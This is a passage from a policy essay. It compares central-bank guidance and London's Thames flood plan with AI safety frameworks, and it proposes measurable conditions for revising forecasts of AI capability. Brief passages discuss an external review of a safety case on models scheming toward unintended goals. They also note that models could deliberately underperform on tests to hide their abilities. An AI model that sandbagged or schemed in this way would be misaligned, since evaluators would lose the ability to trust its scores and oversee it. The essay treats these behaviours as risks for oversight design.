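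The committee had acknowledged this uncertainty in August, when it said that if productivity stayed weak, unemployment would fall faster, slack would run out sooner and the Bank might have to raise rates earlier. Unemployment did fall faster, but in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* the committee judged that slack of 1–1.5% of GDP remained. About half of this slack was mostly due to employees who wanted longer hours, and the unemployment rate does not count them. The rest was the gap between actual unemployment and the rate that the economy could sustain in the medium term. The Bank had put that rate at around 6.5% in August and now put it at 6–6.5%. The 7% threshold was meant to stay above that rate, so it became less suitable when the Bank lowered its estimate.

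Meanwhile inflation had fallen to 2% faster than expected, and none of the knockouts had been triggered. In February the committee published new guidance, to take effect once unemployment reached 7%. Under it, the committee would try to use up the remaining slack over two to three years and would raise rates only gradually. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* confirmed that the original guidance had lapsed when the 6.9% unemployment figure came out. Bank Rate stayed at 0.5%.

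If the guidance had set a trigger, the Bank would have had to raise rates that spring, when inflation was 1.6% and people were still short of work. The looser wording also seems to have confused professionals very little. In a January poll, economists expected unemployment to reach 7% about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast, but they expected the first rate increase only six months earlier. Households were less well informed, and only about a fifth could pick out the guidance from a list.

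The new guidance was harder to check because outsiders cannot observe slack, whereas anyone could compare the unemployment rate with 7%. The committee's members also disagreed about how much slack remained. The US Federal Reserve made a similar change. It had set an unemployment threshold of 6.5% in December 2012, and a year later it expected to keep rates very low until well after unemployment had fallen below that level.

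The Bank had prepared for unemployment reaching 7%, but not for its forecast being wrong. On a straight line from 7.8% to 7% over three years, unemployment would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points in six months, but it fell by 0.7. The committee could have promised in August to re-examine the link between unemployment and slack if the rate dropped half a point below that line. The figures for the three months to November would have met this condition. The committee carried out such a review in February anyway, so the practical gain would have been modest, but the public would have known in advance what would prompt it.

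An automatic penalty suits the banks' test because a bank's losses directly test its forecast of losses. In the Bank of England's guidance, unemployment was a proxy for slack in the economy, just as training compute and pretraining loss are proxies for dangerous ability in AI laws and proposed limits. When a proxy reaches its threshold, a rule can safely trigger an automatic review, with a deadline and a new measurement of what the proxy stands for. Fixing the decision itself in advance is riskier, because the proxy may have become a better or worse guide since the threshold was set.

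## Flood defence: plans that change when indicators reach set values

London's flood plan includes regular reviews in case the sea rises faster or slower than forecast, whereas the Bank of England had not planned for its unemployment forecast being wrong. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan, called Thames Estuary 2100, with its partners in 2012. The plan sets how high each defence must be in each phase and allows the deadlines to change.

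The Thames Estuary's flood defences protect 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency's monitoring review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Upstream of it, walls and embankments keep out ordinary high tides. When a North Sea storm threatens to push the tide over those walls, the agency closes the gates. The walls downstream are higher because the barrier does not protect them.

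### Heights before dates

Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe how the planners worked. They first asked how far the water would have to rise before each part of the system failed, then what could replace or improve that part, and only then how soon the water might get there. On the route that keeps the existing barrier longest, the answers were roughly these:

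| Rise in water level | Response |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position and restore higher walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier and raise the walls downstream |
| More than about 2.3 m | An improved barrier is no longer enough |
| About 5 m | London becomes difficult to protect in its current form |

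Other routes lead to a new barrier further downstream or, in the worst case, a permanent dam across the river. The planners could switch between routes, so they did not have to say how likely each rise was. Their worst case for 2100 was at first a rise of 4.2 metres, and scientists later lowered it to 2.7 metres, with 90 cm the most likely figure. The change did not affect any near-term decision, because every route began with the same inexpensive work.

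### Subtracting the lead time

A decision point is the last moment at which planners can choose an option and still have it ready in time. They estimate when the present defence will stop giving enough protection and subtract the lead time. If the sea rises at a steady rate:

years until decision = H/r − L

H is the further rise the defence can withstand, r is the rise per year, and L is the lead time in years. Suppose a barrier can withstand another 40 cm and a replacement takes 30 years.

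| Rise per year | Barrier falls short | Decision needed | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | Year 50 | Year 20 | 16 cm |
| 10 mm | Year 40 | Year 10 | 10 cm |
| 12.5 mm | Year 32 | Year 2 | 2.5 cm |
| 16 mm | Year 25 | Five years ago | – |

If the sea rises at 10 mm a year instead of 8, the barrier lasts 40 years instead of 50. Construction takes 30 years either way, so the planners have 10 years to decide instead of 20.

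The planners must also decide at a lower water level if the sea rises faster. The rule "decide when the sea has risen 16 cm" works at 8 mm a year. At 10 mm a year, the sea reaches that mark in year 16 and the new barrier opens in year 46, six years too late. The planners have to adjust the mark as the rate changes, or set it low enough for the fastest rise they want to protect against.

Accelerating sea-level rise can mislead planners even if they have the right failure date. Suppose the sea now rises 4 mm a year and that rate increases by 0.16 mm a year every year. The total rise after t years is 4t + 0.08t² millimetres, which reaches 40 cm in year 50, as in the first row of the table. But by year 20, when the decision is due, the sea has risen only 11 cm. It reaches the 16 cm mark in year 26, so the barrier is again six years late.

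The real estuary looks more like this second case. At Southend, near its mouth, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990. The agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest of the UK's 2018 climate projections. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the sea would have to rise by an average of about 13 mm a year to reach the full amount by 2100. The agency found the recent rate comparable to this projection, but the comparison covers only the early years, when the projected rise is slow.

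### What the ten-year review changed

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barriers, people and property at risk, erosion, habitat, the estuary's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update appeared in April 2023.

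| Work | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the barrier's successor or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The sea had not risen faster than the 2012 plan assumed, but the monitoring review gave two reasons to expect an earlier deadline for the upstream walls. The agency had adopted a higher projection, and it had raised its estimate of how high ordinary spring tides already were. Both changes came from better information about the estuary and the climate, and neither required an indicator to cross a set value.

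The barrier decision moved for a different reason. The new option must still work by 2070, but the Environment Agency now allows 30 years to plan and build it instead of 20. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need more time before construction begins. The agency also lengthened the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15.

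The planners had evidence for the longer figure from the start. After the great flood of 1953, the existing barrier and related defences took 30 years to plan and build (*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, 2008). GIZ (2024), Germany's development agency, reports an official estimate of 20 to 30 years for a major change. A ten-year error in the lead time shifts the decision date as much as a ten-year error in the failure date, yet none of the ten indicators tracks how long such projects take.

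The agency also reopened some choices during the review. The original plan favoured two options, improving the barrier where it stands or building a new one at Long Reach, about 15 kilometres downstream. Detailed modelling had led the planners to reject a third, which would let storm tides spill onto marshes set aside for the purpose. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, the options came out much closer, so it put flood storage back on the list. It could not have done so if it had already sold or built on the land.

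However, setting a new deadline does not ensure that walls are raised, because the agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's 3,000 or so fixed defences. The rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency do neglected maintenance itself and charge the owner. Outside the area that law covers, it has no express power to make owners do the work.

### Indicators that signal too late

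The agency wants to close the Thames Barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. In the year from mid-2013 the gates closed 50 times. That would have reached the limit under a rule based on a single year, but rain caused most of the closures. Of the 43 closures by 18 February 2014, 38 were to relieve river flooding and five were to keep out the tide, according to Carbon Brief.

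Averaging over many years removes such false alarms but delays real ones. If closures double every five years, a ten-year average reaches 50 more than four years after the annual figure does, and by then the gates are closing about 92 times a year. The agency avoids part of this delay by forecasting closures from the height of spring tides, which varies less than the weather.

It also plans to stop using the barrier against river floods in west London by 2035, which will reduce the number of closures. That should protect the machinery, but anyone reading the annual count afterwards will need to separate closures for river floods from closures for tidal surges, or the drop could look like slower sea level rise.

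River flows are even harder to interpret. Over 30 years, the time it takes to plan and build a barrier, 93% of the flows that the agency analysed increased, but it could not tell whether this was chance or a lasting change.

The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in closures since the barrier opened. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than anticipated. Closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build.

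If the officials are right, the decision point lies between 2020 and 2030, and may already have passed. The plan still schedules the decision for 2040, which would leave London relying on the old barrier for ten to twenty years longer than it should. Higher upstream walls would let the agency close the gates less often, but they aren't due until 2050, fifteen years after closures reach the limit.

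One problem is that a barrier can fail in more than one way. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* bases the 2070 deadline on the height of storm tides, whereas the officials were worried about wear and lost maintenance time. Planners need to calculate a decision point for each kind of failure and act on the earliest. The agency was already counting closures, but it used the count to decide when to raise the upstream walls, not to set the barrier's own deadline.

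PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency has said its preparations could lead to a decision before 2040. The article also reports that the plan's estimated cost has risen by about 50% since 2012 and that its funding is unclear. Ministers could therefore accept the new date and still not fund the work it requires.

### Two methods for planning this way

In Dewar's assumption-based planning, a method from the research organisation RAND, planners set signposts for each vulnerable assumption. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

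The Thames plan contains a good example, though it does not use these terms. Its forecast of barrier closures assumes that by 2040 the agency will predict every high tide to within 20 cm. Worse predictions would mean more precautionary closures, and the agency says it might then have to raise the upstream walls sooner. The size of the errors is the signpost, and investing in better forecasts is a shaping action. Designing the higher walls early would be a hedge. This is nearly a complete refutation condition because it has a measured quantity, a limit, a date and a revision, but the agency has said only that it "may" make the revision.

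Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the second method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in 2013. For each available action, planners find the tipping point, the conditions beyond which the action no longer meets its objective, and list the actions still open at that point. The resulting diagram looks like a metro map, with lines that end and stations where a traveller can change. The planners then choose a first route and decide which observations would make them switch to another.

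Suppose repairs keep a barrier adequate up to a sea-level rise of 40 cm, an improved barrier works up to 90 cm and a new one up to 150 cm. If developers build houses on the only site for the new barrier, no option remains beyond 90 cm, even though no tipping point or indicator has changed. Dewar's method would catch this only if somebody had listed the site's availability as an assumption. A pathways map makes the loss obvious because the new barrier's line is missing. To guard against this loss, the Environment Agency is trying to secure land for every option by 2050, before it knows exactly where a new barrier would go.

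Keeping options open costs money, and postponing a large project can leave people exposed to flooding. Reeder and Ranger report that an appraisal found the delay worthwhile on the Thames, where inexpensive work on the old defences could put off the need for larger works. London also started with unusually strong protection. The method is weaker where nobody knows the tipping point. Engineers can calculate the tide that would overtop a wall, but the Thames planners struggled to say how much change the estuary's ecosystems could stand. AI developers have the same difficulty with dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold.

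The main difference from AI is that flood planners have more time. The Thames planners can update their plan every ten years because a new barrier takes about 30 years, and they can tolerate some delay, such as publishing in 2023 an update intended for 2022. In proportion, a developer whose new security takes 18 months to build would need to update its plan every six months and publish each update no more than about 18 days late. But detecting a change in an AI trend can take nine months or more.

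## Which observations should change which plan

None of the six AI cases has all six parts of a refutation condition. Among the three older disciplines, only banking has all six. When a case has several rules or tests, the table uses the most complete one.

| Case | Assumption | Measure | Forecast and range | Deviation that counts | Revision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions | Large models follow the small models' power law | Loss on code; coding pass rate | Single values, no range | None | None | OpenAI |
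| Anthropic's doubling test | None stated | "Aggregate capabilities" | Baseline without AI's help, no figure | Double the baseline, no duration | More safeguards, same schedule | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's fivefold test | None stated | Time per model generation | Pace of 2024, no figure | Five times faster for several months | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | OpenAI |
| Pachocki's loss limit | Lower loss brings new abilities | Pretraining loss | Unnamed abilities at 0.68–0.70 | None | None | Nobody named |
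| EU compute threshold | High compute marks the models that need scrutiny | Training compute | None | None | New threshold "when necessary" | European Commission |
| AI Futures Project's timeline | AI speeds up AI research as modelled | AI's contribution to progress | A probability for each date | None in advance | None promised | The forecasters |
| Earthquake contest, 2006–2010 | The team's forecast rates are right | Earthquakes in each cell | Expected number, with a Poisson spread | Outside the 95% range after five years | None | Independent testing centre |
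| Banks' risk models | The model covers losses on 99% of days | Days with larger losses | 2.5 a year, with error tables | Five or more in 250 days | More capital, better model | Bank supervisor |
| Thames flood plan | Water levels follow the projections | Ten indicators | Range of sea-level rises | Water levels for each response; no limit on forecast error | New deadlines or another route | Environment Agency |

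The AI cases usually include something to measure and someone to decide, although the decider is often the organisation whose plan is in question. They are weaker on forecasts, deviations and revisions. Only the timeline gives probabilities, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests give the size of a deviation, though neither company has published the baseline. None of the six cases commits anyone to correcting a failed forecast. The two companies wrote their tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so it isn't surprising that the tests don't change the schedule.

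The earthquake contest shows how to fill the gap in forecasts. Each team's own numbers determined the cutoff for failure, so nobody had to negotiate it afterwards, and no team judged itself. For deviations, AI developers could copy the banking regulators' error tables, which showed how often a rule would penalize a good model or pass a bad one. For revisions, the Thames planners' method of subtracting the lead time suits a safety framework better than the banks' capital penalty, because a developer surprised by fast progress is short of time.

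A bank gets about 250 results a year, but a developer that tests quarterly gets four. Suppose the developer responds when at least two of the four scores are above its 80% forecast range. If the forecast is sound and the scores are independent, it will respond unnecessarily in about 5% of years. If progress is so fast that half of all scores land above the range, it will fail to respond in 31% of years. With so few results, a condition can reliably detect only large departures from the forecast.

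### Proposals that come close

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They identify ten, covering both tests of existing models and forecasts of future ones. For example, developers assume that they have considered every serious threat, and that a model that fails a proxy task cannot do the dangerous task the proxy stands for. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well, and they want development to halt if the justification is inadequate or the tests show unacceptable danger.

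Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to defend the sixfold margin in its 2023 testing schedule before relying on it. The proposal makes developers justify their assumptions from the start, without waiting for a surprising result to call them into question. But "adequately justified" is not a measurable standard, so a regulator could accept an assumption and later have no agreed way to recognise that it had failed.

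*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar but more flexible proposal. Developers would have to supply evidence for their claims, and the institutions using the system would have to show that the evidence applies to their situation. The amount of evidence required would depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what alternatives exist.

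Dynamic safety cases are better at detecting when an accepted assumption fails. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link the claims to ongoing measurements, so they can tell from a bad result which part of the argument needs revision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for frontier AI by Cârlan and others, in which software helps developers revise the argument as the system changes. The paper adds templates that specify which claims and evidence may change, and what should trigger an update.

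*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives a worked example from driving, in which a system has to recognise traffic cones around roadworks. In tests the system found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which supports the claim that it detects them reliably. During simulated driving, a monitor records a violation whenever the system misses too large a share of the nearby cones, and each violation counts against that claim.

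Safety cases for frontier AI are not yet this specific. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument also covered the model's immediate successors for four months, a period Google DeepMind did not tie to any measurement. The reviewers pointed out that Google DeepMind would spend those months working on many of the abilities it had assumed were missing, since planning and awareness of its situation also make a model more useful.

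Google DeepMind could easily have added a measurable limit, for example by restricting the argument to successors scoring no more than three points above the tested model on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI found that the best score on that index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly five points every four months. Google DeepMind's framework instead allows updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

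Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify releasing a finished model. They write that aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording what would undermine a safety argument, including events that have not happened yet, and notes that existing methods typically provide no way to revisit such speculative doubts. A forecast could go on such a card. If the safety case includes the claim "our next model will not reach this score before March", reaching the score sooner defeats the claim, and the developer only has to add what it will do in that case.

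### Three draft conditions

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts Holden Karnofsky's argument that people can agree on the if-then commitments in safety frameworks without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. People can likewise agree on what would refute a forecast without agreeing on whether the forecast is right, since those who trust it should expect the refuting condition never to be met.

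The three conditions below are illustrations. The figure of 14 points a year is Epoch AI's estimate, and the four-month doubling is close to METR's recent measurements. The other numbers are invented.

| Part | Safety framework (faster progress) | Compute threshold (failed proxy) | Timeline (slower progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Progress leaves time to finish each safeguard | No model below 10^25 FLOP can seriously help an attacker | Time horizons double every four months |
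| Measure | Capability score of the developer's best model, released or not, every three months | Number of 100 secret dangerous tasks that the best model below the threshold can do, every six months | 80% time horizon of the best model on a fixed set of tasks, every six months |
| Forecast and 80% range | Rise of 14 points a year; 10 to 18, plus or minus 2 points for measurement error | 25 tasks during 2027; 15 to 35 | Eightfold growth in a year; fourfold to sixteenfold |
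| Deviation and duration | Above the range once (step 1) or twice in a row (step 2) | Above the range twice in a row, or 50 tasks once, confirmed on new tasks within 30 days | Less than fourfold growth after 12 months and less than eightfold after 18 |
| Revision | Step 1: new dates for all safeguards within 30 days. Step 2: no larger training run until the safeguards catch up | Extra duties for that model at once; a proposal within 90 days to add an ability test to the law | New date based on the measured rate; existing safeguards stay |
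| Who decides | An outside evaluator declares the condition met; the board must act | The EU's scientific panel declares it met; the Commission must act | An evaluator with no timeline of its own declares it met; the forecasters must publish a new date |

The safety framework's upper limit is 6.5 points above the starting score after three months and 11 points after six. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the model will have gained 7 points after three months and 14 after six. Both gains exceed the limit, so step 2 begins in month six. If progress is only 50% faster than forecast, step 2 begins in month twelve.

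Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough test of this condition. Suppose Anthropic had adopted it in October 2025, when its best model was on the trend line, and had used its own index. By April the trend predicted a rise of 7 points, and Mythos Preview was almost 6 points above the trend. The total rise of nearly 13 points would have exceeded the limit of 11, so step 1 would have begun. If Anthropic had no better model by July, the same score would have been back within the range, and step 2 would not have begun.

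Step 1 would have been justified, because METR estimated in October that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. A false alarm at this step wastes a few weeks of planning. A false alarm at step 2 delays a training run and perhaps loses the developer its lead over less careful competitors. If the developer misses a real break, it may finish a dangerous model before it can protect the model from theft, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

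For the compute threshold, a false alarm means unnecessary testing and reporting for one company, and some wasted work for officials drafting an amendment. The most likely cause is that the secret tasks have leaked into training data, which is why a score of 50 needs confirmation on new ones. If regulators miss a real failure, no one is required to test a dangerous model, and if its parameters are public, no later rule can withdraw it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) already proposes standards for research papers that combine the two measures, covering claims about models above 10^25 FLOP and claims about dangerous abilities in models below it.

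Suppose the time horizon must double nine more times before AI can automate AI research, which the timeline predicts will take 36 months. If the horizon actually doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year and 4.8-fold in 18 months, which meets the condition. After those 18 months, automation is still 54 months away, instead of the 18 that the original timeline predicts.

Missing this slowdown would lead to years of unnecessary emergency spending and make the public less inclined to believe the next warning. Wrongly detecting a slowdown could lead a government to disband a team it will soon need. The condition therefore changes the date but leaves existing safeguards in place.

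The three conditions should also treat missing results differently. A result at the limit of a test, such as the "at least" 16 hours that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives for Mythos Preview, should never count as evidence of a slowdown. In the safety framework, the same result should count as a score above the range. A regulator that cannot test the best model below the threshold should not assume that model is harmless.

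### Why weaker evidence should be enough to tighten safeguards

Let F be the cost of tightening safeguards unnecessarily and M the cost of failing to tighten them when the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, tightening has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, safeguards should be tightened once the probability of danger exceeds 10% and loosened only when it falls below 10%, which means being more than 90% confident that the danger is absent. If the two errors are equally harmful, either decision requires just over 50% confidence. The asymmetry comes entirely from the difference in harm, so a plan should state the ratio it assumes, which critics can then dispute.

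Decisions that cannot be reversed require more caution. A developer can resume a training run it paused by mistake, but it cannot undo the release of a model's parameters.

Herd and Heinemann's method has a similar asymmetry, since confidence in a claim grows slowly while results are good and drops at once after a violation. They start from a standard formula:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good results and s the number of bad ones. After 18 good results, belief is 0.90. If the formula simply counted results, one bad result would lower belief only to 0.86. Herd and Heinemann consider that decline too slow for safety, so in their method a violation immediately turns some of the belief into disbelief. If a developer ran one test a quarter and counted each as a single result, it would need four and a half years of good results to reach 0.90. It could loosen its safeguards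 sooner only if it had other evidence, such as a better monitoring method.

Some existing rules have the opposite asymmetry. For example, one clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without such safeguards. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) praises the clause for being conditional and transparent, but notes that it relaxes a commitment instead of reducing the risk.

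Restrictions imposed on weak evidence can accumulate, because each one is easy to impose and hard to remove. Repeated false alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out when setting F, such as lost trust and careful developers falling behind careless ones. These restrictions could expire after, say, six months unless new results support them. The developer would then still need strong evidence to loosen its original safeguards, but not to end a precaution that later tests didn't support.

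### Objections to refutation conditions

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because a prediction follows from many assumptions. When the prediction fails, the result does not show which assumption was wrong. An unexpectedly high capability score could mean that algorithms improved faster than forecast, that the developer used more compute, or that the test questions leaked. The developer could therefore blame a leak and keep its plan.

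If models are improving too quickly for the safeguards, a safety framework's schedule is wrong whether chips or algorithms are responsible, so the cause often doesn't matter at first. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* observes that action can be justified without "a uniquely identified explanation". The developer can revise the schedule immediately and reverse the change if an outside evaluator confirms that the test questions leaked.

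If a smaller model catches up with models above a compute threshold, the remedy depends on how it caught up. Forecasting each assumption separately helps identify the cause. Suppose a developer expects compute to triple and algorithms to become three times as efficient, which would increase effective compute ninefold, but the actual increase is 18-fold. The compute forecast was wrong if compute grew sixfold, and the algorithm forecast was wrong if compute only tripled, because algorithms must then have become six times as efficient. Separate forecasts narrow Duhem's problem but do not remove it, because the estimate of algorithmic progress has its own assumptions. AI evaluators also lack a complete record of what a model can do, unlike Herd and Heinemann's simulator, which stores the position of every cone.

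Developers may also try to game published conditions. A developer could test a weaker model than its best one, or forecast progress so fast that no result would exceed the range. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of a pause encourages superficial compliance. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test. The outside reviewers said Google DeepMind's safety case did not rule this out.

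Keeping the condition secret would be worse, since outsiders could not tell whether the developer had honoured it. The developer can publish the rule and keep only the test questions secret. The evaluator should choose which unreleased models to test. As with banks, missed tests should count against the developer, and inflated forecasts should carry a penalty, in this case earlier deadlines for its safeguards. These measures do not fully solve the problem of models hiding their abilities, so low scores should count for less when evaluators cannot rule out such hiding.

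A company may find it easier to rewrite the condition than to manipulate the test. *Silent Revision* found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, which repeatedly removed numerical values. California has required developers to explain revisions since January 2026. In the five revisions since then, developers' accounts failed to fully identify 67% of material changes, compared with 60% in the three before. Eight revisions are too few to show that the requirement had no effect, but they give little reason to rely on it alone.

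Another objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to adapt to each system and its circumstances. Forecasts also age quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, but only in October, so a condition based on time horizons could have missed the change for six months.

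A refutation condition is used to decide when another rule has become outdated, but it can become outdated too. Whoever sets the condition can give it an expiry date and publish its replacement before then. They would score both versions for a few months, as the earthquake testing centre did with a corrected forecast, so that nobody could escape a bad result by changing the test. In Europe, this could fit into an existing routine, because the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to reassess their frameworks at least once a year and to send any update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

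The last difficulty is that the most useful data are confidential. Capability scores for unreleased models can help competitors, and details of dangerous tests can help attackers. But the public only needs to know whether a condition was met, and an outside judge can check that without publishing the data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that a company can give an outside reviewer access to confidential evidence. The Anthropic report METR reviewed relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public information.

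The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that developers disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Their review took six people about one day a week for three months. The safety case was meant to hold for four months, so only one month remained when they finished. Checking a score against a limit agreed beforehand should take much less time than reviewing a whole argument. But the judge still needs access to the developer's best model and the right to publish the result, and a company that grants these voluntarily can withdraw them just when a score is about to exceed the limit.
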